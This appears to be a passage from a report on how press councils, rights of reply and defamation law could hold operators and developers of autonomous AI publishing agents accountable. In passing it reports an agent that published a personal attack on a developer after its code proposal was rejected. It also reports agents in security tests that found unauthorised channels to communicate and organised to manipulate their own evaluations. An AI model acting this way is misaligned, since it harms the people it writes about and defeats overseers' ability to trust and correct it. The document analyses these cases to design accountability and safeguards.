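IPSO can fine a publisher only after a separate standards investigation, which it may open if it suspects serious and systemic breaches. The maximum fine is £1 million, according to presscouncils.eu's *IPSO Independent Press Standards Organisation*. The campaign group Trans Media Watch wrote on an undated page that IPSO had never opened such an investigation.

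### The Telegraph's untraceable bankers

In May 2025 The Telegraph's website ran a story about a couple who earned £345,000 a year and could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist, told IPSO that he didn't believe the family existed. The photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014. Many readers suspected AI was involved, but The Telegraph denied it. Press Gazette's *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* confirmed that a real journalist had written the story after a phone interview, apparently with a man who gave a false name.

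IPSO's ruling in *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) is a good guide to how it might treat an agent's invented story. The Telegraph removed the article after seven hours and apologised 24 days after publishing it, but refused to tell IPSO how it came to be published, citing confidential internal inquiries. The committee upheld the complaint without that explanation, because publishers have to demonstrate the care they took and The Telegraph had produced no evidence of adequate checks. On that reasoning, an operator couldn't defend a false article by saying that nobody knows why the model wrote it. A source record would be the natural evidence of care.

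The committee also decided a correction was not enough, because nobody could say which details were true. It ordered The Telegraph to publish the adjudication as a separate article, with a link in the top half of the homepage for 24 hours. IPSO received the complaint on May 26, 2025, and concluded it on February 12, 2026. In those eight and a half months, an agent working at RuntimeWire's October pace would have published about 12,500 more articles.

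HoldtheFrontPage's *IPSO partially upholds complaint over court report* links to a story about another case, which might bear more directly on AI. A regional daily's website posted a guide to a property law that did not exist, and the complainant claimed that AI had written the guide.

### What press councils require of AI

IPSO applies its existing rules to AI-generated content. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, its standards policy officer, Elizabeth Steigenberger, writes that the Editors' Code covers all published content, whatever tools the publisher used, and that the publisher is always responsible. The law firm Wiggin quotes IPSO as saying that "people not technology should make the final decisions". That is IPSO's opinion about good practice, and the accuracy clause doesn't specify who or what must do the checking. The committee that writes the Code took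 suggestions for changes until April 10, 2026, and Wiggin thought AI might get more attention in any revision.

Impress has gone further and amended its code. The revised version requires human editorial oversight of AI-generated content and clear labels, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In its best practice note, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Impress interprets this as human review of every AI-written item before publication. Unlike the code, the note isn't binding. It also recommends keeping a record of AI use in sensitive stories, including the tool, the prompt, the time and the person who approved the final text. Such a record could help a publisher defend itself against a complaint.

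The Press Council of South Africa reached nearly the same rule without amending its code. Its *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that the existing code applies in full, that members answer for everything they publish, and that AI-generated material "must be checked by human eyes and hands". An agent that publishes articles no human has read would break both this guidance and Impress's code, even if every article were accurate.

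### Whether an operator could join

IPSO can regulate anyone who publishes editorial content online for British readers, and its regulations bar it from refusing membership unfairly. They don't require articles to be written by a person. However, the standard contract, IPSO's *Scheme Membership Agreement* (2025), is written for a company registered in England and Wales, so a hobbyist would probably have to form a company to join.

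The operator would promise to follow the Code, deal promptly with complaints, obey IPSO's decisions and hand over documents on request, except any that would reveal a confidential source. A senior person would have to report to IPSO every year. The contract also mentions the conduct of a member's "agents", in the legal sense of people who act for the company. Articles written by the software would count as the publisher's own.

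The annual report could be the most useful part. In it, a publisher must name the responsible person, describe how it trains staff and include any internal guidance its journalists use, and IPSO then publishes the report. An agent's closest equivalent to internal guidance is its instruction file. If IPSO read the rule that way, the public could see whether an agent's instructions were as combative as MJ Rathbun's.

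| | IPSO | Impress |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest annual fee | About £200 in 2024 | £50 plus tax |
| Time for the publisher to settle a complaint | Up to 28 days | 21 days |
| Rule on AI | Existing code applies | A person must review AI content before publication |
| Could an agent publish unread? | Possibly, if automated checks count as taking care | No |

The fees, which come from a copy of IPSO's 2024 joining page and from Impress, would not deter many operators, but the conditions might. Mediahuis's system, in which an editor reviews each story, could meet Impress's rule on review. To meet the same rule, Redazione Zero would have to hire people to read its articles or have Salmeri read them. IPSO is more flexible, but an operator who joined would have to find out whether automated checks satisfy a rule written for journalists.

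Operators who do not join a press regulator face no complaints procedure except their own. IPSO's *How to complain* tells people with complaints about non-members to contact the publication, which in MJ Rathbun's case would have meant writing to the agent.

### Asking for a reply before publication

If the agent had asked Tarnwick Foods about the fine before publishing, someone there would probably have said that the regulator had fined a different company. Asking for a reply is a courtesy, but it can also catch errors that a comparison with the source document misses.

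An agent should ask whenever it plans to publish a serious accusation against an identifiable person or company. It should disclose at once that it is an AI, unlike "Michael Chen" of Acutus, and give the recipient a way to reach a person:

> An AI agent wrote this message for [site]. [Name] runs the site and is responsible for it. We plan to report that the food safety regulator has fined Tarnwick Foods €180,000. Is this correct? If you reply by 5 p.m. on March 4, we will include your response in the article. You can speak to [name] at [number].

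The message has to contain every serious allegation, because people can't answer allegations they haven't seen. The agent shouldn't send it to a guessed address, because a wrong guess would reveal the accusation to a stranger.

There is no accepted rule for how long to wait for a reply. One working day seems reasonable for a company answering a question about a public document. A private person accused of something that happened years ago may need a week to find records or get advice. An agent can write the article in a minute whenever the reply comes, so it has little excuse for a short deadline. Silence doesn't confirm anything, especially since spam filters may catch automated messages, as one caught Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Before a serious accusation is published without a reply, a human should phone the person or company accused.

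An editor should be able to decide against asking for comment if the warning could lead someone to destroy evidence or threaten a witness. An agent that asked for comment on all of its 48 articles a day would exhaust the people it wrote to. It should ask only about accusations and put everything about one person in one message.

The response should appear beside the accusation, and also in the headline or summary if it disputes the main claim. The agent should quote the response, because a model's paraphrase could weaken a denial, and have an ordinary program check the quotation against the original message. A person should read the response before the agent publishes it, since it might libel somebody else or contain instructions aimed at the agent. If the response arrives after the article is published, the operator should add it near the top and send it through every channel that carried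 the original. Publishing a denial doesn't replace a correction, so an operator who knows that the story about the fine is false has to say so rather than leave that to Tarnwick Foods.

### Voluntary and legal rights of reply

IPSO members promise by contract to allow a reply after publication, which publishers outside IPSO have not done. The IPSO ruling on The Telegraph quotes the Editors' Code, which calls for "a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies" when someone reasonably asks.

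Germany's right of reply does not depend on membership. Under section 20 of the State Media Treaty, a person affected by a factual claim on a journalistic website can demand that the site publish a reply free of charge. The site must publish it promptly, in the same style as the claim and directly linked to it, and keep it up as long as the claim stays online. The person does not have to prove the claim false first. The right does not cover opinions, so it would have helped Shambaugh answer the agent's invented details but not its description of him as insecure.

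France's right of reply dates from its press law of 1881, and a 2004 law extended it to the internet. Neither country's right depends on a human having written the article, so both should apply to an agent's work. But a person seeking a reply still has to find the operator, and may have to go to court if the operator refuses.

### Hosts, ombudsmen and certificates

A complaint to the host is often quicker and can work when the operator is anonymous. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content, and requires larger platforms to let users appeal their decisions. But a host usually can't tell whether a regulator fined Tarnwick Foods. It can remove the article or suspend the account, but the company also needs a correction. Hosts can also silence accurate publishers, as Facebook did with the Kansas Reflector. A press council's ruling would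 give a host better grounds to act than an accusation alone.

Some publishers appoint a news ombudsman to judge complaints independently of their editors. The Guardian, which is not in IPSO, has had one since 1997, called the readers' editor. A publisher can abolish the post whenever it wants, as The New York Times did in 2017. A person running one agent could hardly afford an ombudsman, but 20 operators could share one. They should pay a year in advance, so that none can withhold the money after an unwelcome decision.

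Certification checks a publisher's procedures before anyone complains. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, has outside auditors compare a newsroom's procedures with a published standard. A certificate does not show whether a particular article is true. Auditors could test an agent more directly than a newsroom, by giving the agent's checker articles with planted errors. The certificate should lapse when the operator changes the model or the main instructions, because the auditors tested a different system.

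### Institutions made for agents

Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents need institutions of their own, because human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, while operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents. Identifiable people or organisations therefore have to be accountable for their agents, with records of what the agents did and which models they used. The paper sets out seven principles, including appeals against decisions, reviewers that use different models, and a publication record that people can revise.

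Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents. It holds lasting operators accountable, keeps a public log of decisions and provides for corrections after publication. Törnberg also proposes that operators earn credits by reviewing other agents' work and spend them to submit their own. A complaints body could adapt this by requiring every operator who publishes to help handle complaints, so that its capacity would grow with the number of articles.

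The paper reports no results from MoltJournal, which its author runs, and warns that credits may encourage superficial reviews and collusion. Its opening example is a reason to be cautious about letting agents judge each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate, and some organised to manipulate their own evaluations. An agent could sort complaints and collect evidence, but people should make the rulings.

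Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what an agent would need to take part in being held to account. They divide the process into three stages much like Kun's, except that the last can lead to a remedy as well as a sanction. To prepare, the agent has to record what it knew at each decision, which options it considered, why it chose the one it did and what happened.

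An invented earthquake illustrates the process. A robot delivers supplies late because it meets an obstacle that is not on its map. The human supervisor asks why it did not request a new map, and learns that a rule allowed this only if the map was at least a day old. The supervisor shortens the limit to an hour and orders more mapping flights, postponing the drones' maintenance to make time. Several drones then break down. A second inquiry finds that the supervisor never consulted a technician.

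Nobody in this story needs to punish the first robot, because questioning it exposes a bad rule. The second inquiry shows why operators have to be answerable too. The robot can correctly report which rule it followed, but a language model may not be able to, so a complaints body should rely on logs made at the time. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and have not tested such a system.

They also assume that a rational agent will take more care over tasks for which it might face sanctions. That may not hold for a publishing agent. A ruling changes its behaviour only if somebody adds the ruling to its instructions or memory, changes its software or trains the model on it. The operator can later undo the first three. The paper's list of four remedies, which comes from research on public services, helps to separate what an agent can do from what its operator has to do:

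| Remedy | The agent | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the error right | Can publish and distribute the correction | Has to authorise it |
| Compensation | Has no money of its own | Can pay |
| Punishment | Can stop, but an identical copy can replace it | Can lose money, reputation or membership |
| Preventing a repeat | Can run under a new rule or check | Has to install the rule and leave it in place |

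Suspending an agent while someone repairs it is still worthwhile. But suspension works as a punishment only if it covers every agent that the operator runs, which requires knowing who the operator is.

### The dispute over self-regulation

Critics have complained for decades that press councils cannot control publishers because membership is voluntary, impose weak penalties and are too close to the industry. In Britain the argument is mainly about IPSO. After an inquiry into phone hacking by newspapers, a 2013 Royal Charter created the Press Recognition Panel to check whether press regulators are independent and effective. The panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) says that Impress meets the charter's 29 criteria and that IPSO currently does not. IPSO has never sought the panel's approval.

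The big publishers object that the Charter is a step towards state regulation, which could interfere with press freedom. Parliament had also passed a law that could have made publishers outside an approved regulator pay their opponents' legal costs even when the publishers won. No government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. The publishers' objection is serious because a government that can decide which regulators count has some influence over the press, even if it never uses that influence.

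Voluntary membership is a bigger problem with agents than with newspapers. A newspaper has an address and advertisers, so people can put pressure on it to join. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to reveal a name just to sign the contract. An honest operator has more reason to join, since membership would help readers tell the site from one like Acutus. But that works only if readers look for the membership mark and hosts and search engines give it some weight.

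Weak penalties also matter more for agent-run sites. An adjudication on The Telegraph's homepage embarrasses people whose names and careers are attached to the paper, but an anonymous site has much less to lose. Large fines would not solve this, because the Charter's criteria call for fines of up to 1 percent of turnover, which is at most £200 for an agent-run site earning £20,000 a year. But a regulator can ask an agent's operator for a repair that applies to every later article, which it can't get from a newspaper. IPSO can already require further action when a member's arrangements for meeting standards are at fault, so it could require a new check and ask to see the test results.

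The charge that IPSO is close to the industry has a factual basis. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* welcomes a five-year funding settlement agreed with the publishers IPSO regulates, and editors help write the Code. But IPSO's chair and six independent members hold seven of the Complaints Committee's 12 seats, and serving editors of newspapers that are or could be members cannot sit on it. With agents, the bias might run the other way, because established publishers would help judge cheap competitors. A rule that a person must read everything protects newsrooms from competition as well as the public from errors. A council set up by AI companies would again be close to the industry it judged. Mixed membership, with neither group in the majority, seems the better choice.

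Another weakness is that councils mostly wait for complaints. IPSO can open some inquiries itself, but not over accuracy alone unless it begins a full standards investigation. The Express had seven upheld complaints in 2024, the most of any title. Press Gazette's *Express had most IPSO breaches in 2024* reports finding about 100 articles by IPSO members that contained entirely fictitious information from dubious public relations companies. An agent whose articles have few readers may draw few complaints, so a council could require access to its logs and check a random sample.

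AI can also overwhelm a council with complaints. Press Gazette's *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* reports 25,000 complaints about coverage of one arts executive, nearly four times as many as IPSO received in all of 2024. It also reports that some of the people named as complainants told IPSO they had not understood that it would receive their data. IPSO can combine such complaints into one, so their number does not decide the outcome, but its staff still had to write to everyone who had used the platform.

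The argument against state control still applies when software writes the articles. A government that licensed publishing agents could refuse licences to its critics, which would keep people from reading what those critics' agents publish. The argument is much weaker against requiring an operator to label automated text, give a contact address or publish a reply. Germany requires all three in some form without having an official decide whether each article is true before it appears. Councils and courts are left to judge accuracy, and a council has authority only over operators who have agreed to accept it.

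## Who is liable when an agent publishes a falsehood

A court has authority over an operator whether or not the operator has agreed to it. The usual claim over a harmful falsehood is defamation, which includes libel. The leading AI cases so far are against companies that ran their own models, so they only partly apply to a person who runs another company's model on their own blog.

### What the injured person has to prove

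In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally must prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault in doing so, and harmed them. Tarnwick Foods, the company in the invented example of the wrongly reported fine, could prove most of this easily. The regulator's announcement shows the report was false. The article named the company on a public website, and a supermarket that cancelled an order because of the article could testify to the harm.

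Agents complicate each part of a defamation claim. An agent's post may mix facts with opinions, and only false statements of fact can be defamatory. A court would probably treat MJ Rathbun's statement that Shambaugh acted out of insecurity as opinion, but an invented detail about his life could be a false statement of fact. Publication requires only that one person other than the subject receive the statement, so an agent's private email to a source can be enough. Identification depends on whom readers would reasonably think the statement is about, so it doesn't help the operator if the agent confused two companies. Harm is harder to trace when people read the falsehood in an AI assistant's summary and never see the original article.

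Fault causes the most trouble, because it usually depends on what somebody knew or should have done, and nobody read the text.

### Whose carelessness counts

How much fault a plaintiff in the United States has to prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person normally has to prove at least negligence, meaning the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this doesn't require spite. The Supreme Court set this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson*, it explained that a publisher is reckless if it had serious doubts about the statement.

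An operator who never reads the agent's posts has no doubts about them, so the rule, taken literally, rewards operators for not reading. An editor who publishes a story about a senator despite worrying that it is false can be held liable, while an operator who publishes 1,500 unread stories a month may not be.

In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper had avoided evidence that might have disproved its story. The Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. An operator who turned off a fact-checker because it kept holding back stories about one politician would therefore be in a weak position, while one who never had a fact-checker might only be negligent.

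It is also unclear how courts would treat the agent's own records. Suppose its log contains "could not verify the fine, publishing anyway". If a reporter had written that, a court could hold the reporter's employer responsible. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Under that view, the agent has no knowledge that a court could attribute to its operator. The log would still be good evidence that the operator had set the agent up carelessly, and it would be very damaging to the operator's case if the operator had read it.

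Under English law, a claimant has to show serious harm but doesn't have to prove fault. The publisher then has to establish a defence. One defence requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, which would be hard to show for an operator who didn't know the statement existed. In the United States, by contrast, not having read the text can protect an operator sued by a public figure.

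### An answer to one person

The best-known American case concerned a false answer that ChatGPT gave to only one person. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

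Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reasons for ruling against Walters. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage. He also failed to prove fault, partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make errors. The court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

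The ABA Journal reported that Walters's lawyer was considering his options after the ruling. Tedone's review of the case a year later, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), mentions no appeal. Tedone finds the outcome hard to dispute on the facts, but expects harder cases when more people see a falsehood and rely on it.

Walters probably gives the operator of a publishing agent little protection, because an article has many readers, most of whom know nothing about the software and may be reading a copy that has lost its AI label. A plaintiff could also use industry standards and practices as evidence of what a reasonable publisher does. Impress's code, for example, requires a person to oversee AI-generated content, and many newsrooms check quotations against their sources. These standards and practices do not bind an operator outside the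 press, but an American jury could consider them when deciding what reasonable care requires.

### Robby Starbuck and Wolf River Electric

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two AI companies. He first sued Meta, in April 2025, over its chatbot's statement that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The parties settled four months later, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026), so no court ruled on the case.

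In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. It can now move to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence.

The ruling is a weaker win than it may appear, because Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is merely possible. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had produced output stating that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly lying. Adams let the figure stand for now, along with other alleged output stating that Google had deliberately engineered the AI to damage political opponents. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines the theory behind this second allegation,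 that such output from a chatbot would help prove its maker's malice. Models often generate false explanations of their own behaviour, so internal emails and test results would be far better evidence.

Starbuck's earlier complaints to Google matter more for operators. He had publicly complained to Google about false answers in 2023 and 2024, and wrote to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless, and Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not show this. Adams thought it possible that the right people had received the letters and done nothing. Someone who runs an agent alone can hardly make Google's argument, because an email to the site's contact address goes straight to the person responsible.

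Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River probably isn't a public figure, so it may only have to prove negligence. It says it can name customers who left because of the summaries, including one who cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

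Those figures are the company's own, and no court has tested them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. That decision concerned only which court should hear the case.

### Two German orders

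The Grok case in Hamburg comes closest to an agent publishing on its own. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers people on X from its own account. It wrongly stated that Campact, a German campaign group, received government money. Campact found the statement because the exchange was public, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025). heise online's *LG Hamburg* explains that the company has to make sure its AI doesn't repeat the claim. A full trial could still reach a different result.

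In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the Munich Regional Court held Google liable for AI Overviews that had linked two publishers to fraud. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can follow the links to check. The court replied that the summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, according to Connor of the broadcaster DW. A search on February 10, 2026, after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning, still produced much the same answer, as PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the court's order. It said it would appeal, and the judgment was not final when DW reported it.

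The German plaintiffs succeeded quickly partly because they sought an order to stop the falsehood rather than damages. A German court can order a person to stop spreading a falsehood without finding that anybody was careless, whereas damages normally require fault. This remedy works well in cases about agents because the court doesn't have to decide what the operator knew. But the order comes after the damage, and it is useless if nobody can find the operator.

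In all of these cases, the defendants, including Google and xAI, both developed the AI and operated the service that delivered its words. Most publishing agents have separate developers and operators, so a court would have to choose between them or divide the liability.

### The operator

The operator is most closely connected to the published text because they chose to run the agent and gave it somewhere to publish. In *You can't blame the AI*, Heaton (2026) summarises an argument by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, so it should not escape liability by using software instead.

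Operators can reply that they chose the agent's purpose but not its words. American law generally holds employers liable for the wrongs of employees but not of independent contractors, who decide how to do the job. An agent that picks its own subjects looks more like a contractor. A hobbyist who has installed a popular program may also have no idea how it will behave a few days later.

This defence is weaker for publishing agents than for some other kinds. If an agent runs up a bill while booking a flight, its owner can plausibly say that spending the money was never part of the job. A publishing agent's operator can't say that as easily, because publishing is the agent's whole job. A newspaper that prints a freelancer's libel is liable as the publisher, whether or not the freelancer was an employee, and an operator whose agent publishes on the operator's own site is in much the same position.

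California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An operator may still use other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that another party was more to blame, and the plaintiff must still prove fault. If a senator sued a Californian operator over a false statement, the operator could still argue that they didn't know it was false, because the actual malice rule comes from the Constitution and a state law cannot change it.

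The European Union has no equivalent law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after the member states failed to agree. Each country's own law therefore still governs defamation, and an operator may face different rules in Germany and Ireland for the same article. Labelling AI text as Article 50 of the AI Act requires does not make a false accusation in it lawful.

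An operator might try to avoid personal liability by running the agent through a company. In July 2026, Delaware officials presented a plan for a new type of company that software could run by itself, according to Claims Journal (2026). Someone defamed by such a company could at least sue it, but whether they could collect any money would depend on what the company owned, so lawmakers would be wise to require insurance.

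### The developer

The case for holding developers liable is that they can prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. One change to the software could make every copy of an agent ask for approval before it publishes an accusation. Developers also tend to have more money than the people who run agents.

A developer whose software runs on other people's machines never sees the text it publishes, and making volunteers pay for every false sentence would probably end the release of free programs such as OpenClaw. American product liability law is an awkward alternative because it mostly compensates for physical injury and property damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, has the same limit and does not compensate for a damaged reputation.

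In the Walters case, a brief from a legal clinic at New York University proposed a middle way. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, a developer's liability would depend on whether a safer design was available. That test works quite well for agents. A setting that holds posts about named people for approval is easy to add, and coding agents already often ask before running a command. It would be harder to show that a developer could have stopped its model from ever confusing two companies.

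Developers also use contracts to pass the risk on to users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The documents consistently gave users rights in the tools' output and made them responsible for checking it. Some, including those for Cursor and Replit, required users to cover the company's losses from certain claims. Anthropic limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid. OpenAI offered some business customers protection against claims over output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features.

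These terms bind the operator, who accepted them. Tarnwick Foods never agreed to them, so it can still sue whomever the law allows. If it won against the developer, the developer could try to recover the money from the operator, but would get very little if the operator were a hobbyist with no savings.

Terms of service can also affect who counts as the publisher. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI cited its terms in the Walters case to argue that ChatGPT was only "a private drafting tool" and that users were responsible for the output. The argument fits poorly with a chatbot that answers questions about real people, but it fits a publishing agent fairly well, because if the model's output is a draft, the operator whose software posts it unread published it.

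### The host and Section 230

American hosts have a strong defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. GitHub would therefore almost certainly not be liable for a libel on a blog that an operator's agent kept there, even if GitHub had ignored a complaint about it.

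A host can still claim this protection when a machine wrote the text. The law protects a service from liability for the words of "another information content provider", which means a person or entity at least partly responsible for creating them. An agent is not a legal person, but its operator set it up and told it to blog. That makes the operator at least partly responsible for the text, so the host can name the operator as the other provider.

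The Section 230 defence probably fails when a company's own AI produced the falsehood. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, because the company's own system produced the words. This is a scholarly opinion, although Google did not include Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case. Section 230 might protect X if a stranger's agent libelled someone there, but not if Grok did.

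An operator might claim the same protection, since the law also covers users who pass on other people's material. That could work if an agent reposts a regulator's announcement word for word, but if it writes a summary that turns a suspicion into a conviction, the new claim is the agent's own. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to "Editorializing" About Third-Party Content* discusses a Minnesota case that made a similar distinction for posts by people. A Facebook user had shared someone else's letter with an added comment, and the protection did not cover the comment. Operators could also argue that the model's developer provided the words, but they would have to show that they had no part in creating them.

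There is a good argument for making hosts do more, since the victim of an anonymous operator may have nobody else to sue. But a host that risked paying damages would delete accurate articles as soon as anybody complained. European hosts face a milder version of this pressure, because they can lose their protection from liability if they learn that content is illegal and don't act quickly. In England, a website that follows a set procedure for complaints has a defence. It can lose that defence if it ignores a complaint about a poster whom the claimant cannot identify, so hosts there have a reason to know who their operators are.

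### The reputational attack in stages

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility between an operator and a developer, and applies it to the attack on Shambaugh. It classifies each step of an incident separately instead of assigning blame for the whole. For the harmful step, a court would use the agent's log to determine whether a person had given the agent a goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connects that goal to what the agent did, whether the agent had permission for that kind of action, and whether it did something risky, such as harming a third party, without asking for confirmation.

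At the first stage, the operator gave the agent the lawful goal of finding bugs, proposing fixes, responding on GitHub and blogging about the work. The agent chose how to pursue it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, so the operator is not automatically liable for the agent's methods.

At the second stage, the agent turned a rejected proposal into a personal attack. Yao sees this as a move towards "autonomous drift", in which the agent pursues an aim that no person gave it. In the comparable legal case, a delivery driver abandons the route for a private errand, and the employer is no longer liable from that point. Yao would transfer the liability to the developer for building a system that could drift.

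The second stage of Yao's analysis is the least convincing. The operator's instruction file included directions to hold strong opinions and not back down, and the agent's log describes the post as a response to the rejection. The attack therefore seems to follow from the agent's goal, which by Yao's own test would make it an unauthorised method, not a new aim. Similarly, a driver whose employer has said "never give way" is still on the employer's route when he rams another car. A court would also want to know whether the operator or the agent wrote the line about not backing down.

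At the third stage, the agent published the post without anyone's approval. It had permission to blog, but the post affected a third party and could have had legal consequences. Yao thinks the developer could bear most of the responsibility here if the software neither required review of such posts nor set narrower permissions for them. The operator's share would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warnings.

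Small changes in the facts would change the outcome. Yao gives no percentages, but the approach points in these directions:

| What happened before the attack | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, and the software had no review step | At fault mainly for giving the agent so much freedom | Probably bears most of the fault |
| Someone had told the operator that the agent insulted people | Much more at fault for letting it continue | Still at fault for the missing review step |
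| The software held posts about people, and the operator knowingly switched this off | Probably bears most of the fault | Less at fault, unless the warning was vague |
| Both the warning and the switched-off review step | Perhaps reckless as well as negligent | Little fault if the warnings were clear |

The third row depends on what the operator agreed to. Yao would not let a developer avoid liability just because the operator ticked a box marked "send replies autonomously". An operator who ticks it may expect the agent to answer questions about code, but has hardly consented to false accusations. The software would need to warn specifically about posts that accuse people, or ask again before publishing one.

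In the second row, the timing of the warning matters. MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the angry reactions only after the attack was online, and then left it there. A California case, *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), suggests how a court might treat that. A tavern's staff learned of a defamatory message on the men's room wall and did not remove it promptly. The appeals court held that a jury could find the owner liable for keeping it up, although a stranger had written it. Courts have been reluctant to apply this rule online, where Section 230 usually protects a site from liability for a stranger's words. An operator whose own agent wrote the falsehood has less claim to that protection.

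All this depends on the log. If the records are missing or look selective, Yao would let the court assume the worst about whoever controlled them. In the Rathbun case, that would mainly be the operator, because no model company had a complete record.

No court has adopted Yao's framework, and Shambaugh didn't think the post was libellous. The framework is most useful for showing operators and developers which decisions they might have to explain.

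### Laws that reward a prompt correction

Some American states limit what a publisher has to pay if it corrects a falsehood in time. California does this in section 48a of its Civil Code. North Dakota, Texas and Washington have adopted versions of a 1993 model law, the Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, with some changes.

| | California, section 48a | Uniform Act |
|---|---|---|
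| Whom it protects | Broadcasters, and news publications that appear at least weekly, in print or online | Anyone who publishes |
| Time to ask for a correction | 20 days after learning of the statement | 90 days after learning of it |
| Time to publish one | Three weeks after receiving the demand | 45 days after receiving the request |
| What a publisher who corrects in time may still owe | Proven financial losses | Proven financial losses |

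The person harmed can also recover less if they don't ask for a correction. In California they can recover only their financial losses if they never sent a proper demand, and the Uniform Act sets the same limit for someone who made no good-faith attempt to ask within 90 days. Texas has shortened the publisher's deadline to 30 days. Georgia has a narrower rule, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) notes that Walters could not have won punitive damages there because he never asked OpenAI for a correction.

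The Uniform Act should cover an agent's operator, since it applies to individuals as well as companies and to electronic text. A correction must identify the false statement and be likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original. MJ Rathbun's apology would have failed this test because it didn't identify any false statement. The retraction notice for Tarnwick Foods would meet the requirements much better, especially if the operator also sent it to newsletter readers and partner sites.

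California's law is less certain. An agent that publishes news on a website every day fits the definition, which does not require human writers, but an agent's programming diary might not count as news. Courts have also said the rule protects publishers who lack the time to check everything. In 1983 a California appeals court denied the *National Enquirer* that protection, partly because the tabloid prepared its stories well in advance. An operator could argue that an agent publishes within minutes. The plaintiff would reply that the operator chose that speed and could have held the article for a person to read.

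Even where these laws apply, they do not replace checking. If Tarnwick Foods lost a €2 million contract because of the false report, a correction within 31 hours would not remove liability for that loss. A private person who lost friends and sleep but no money could have almost nothing left to claim after a timely correction. That is harsh, although many people who sue for libel want the record corrected more than they want damages.

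An operator with no working contact address gains little from these laws. In states with the Uniform Act, a person who has honestly tried to reach the operator keeps the right to full damages, and the operator may miss the deadline without knowing that the time limit has started to run.

### Falsehoods that defame nobody

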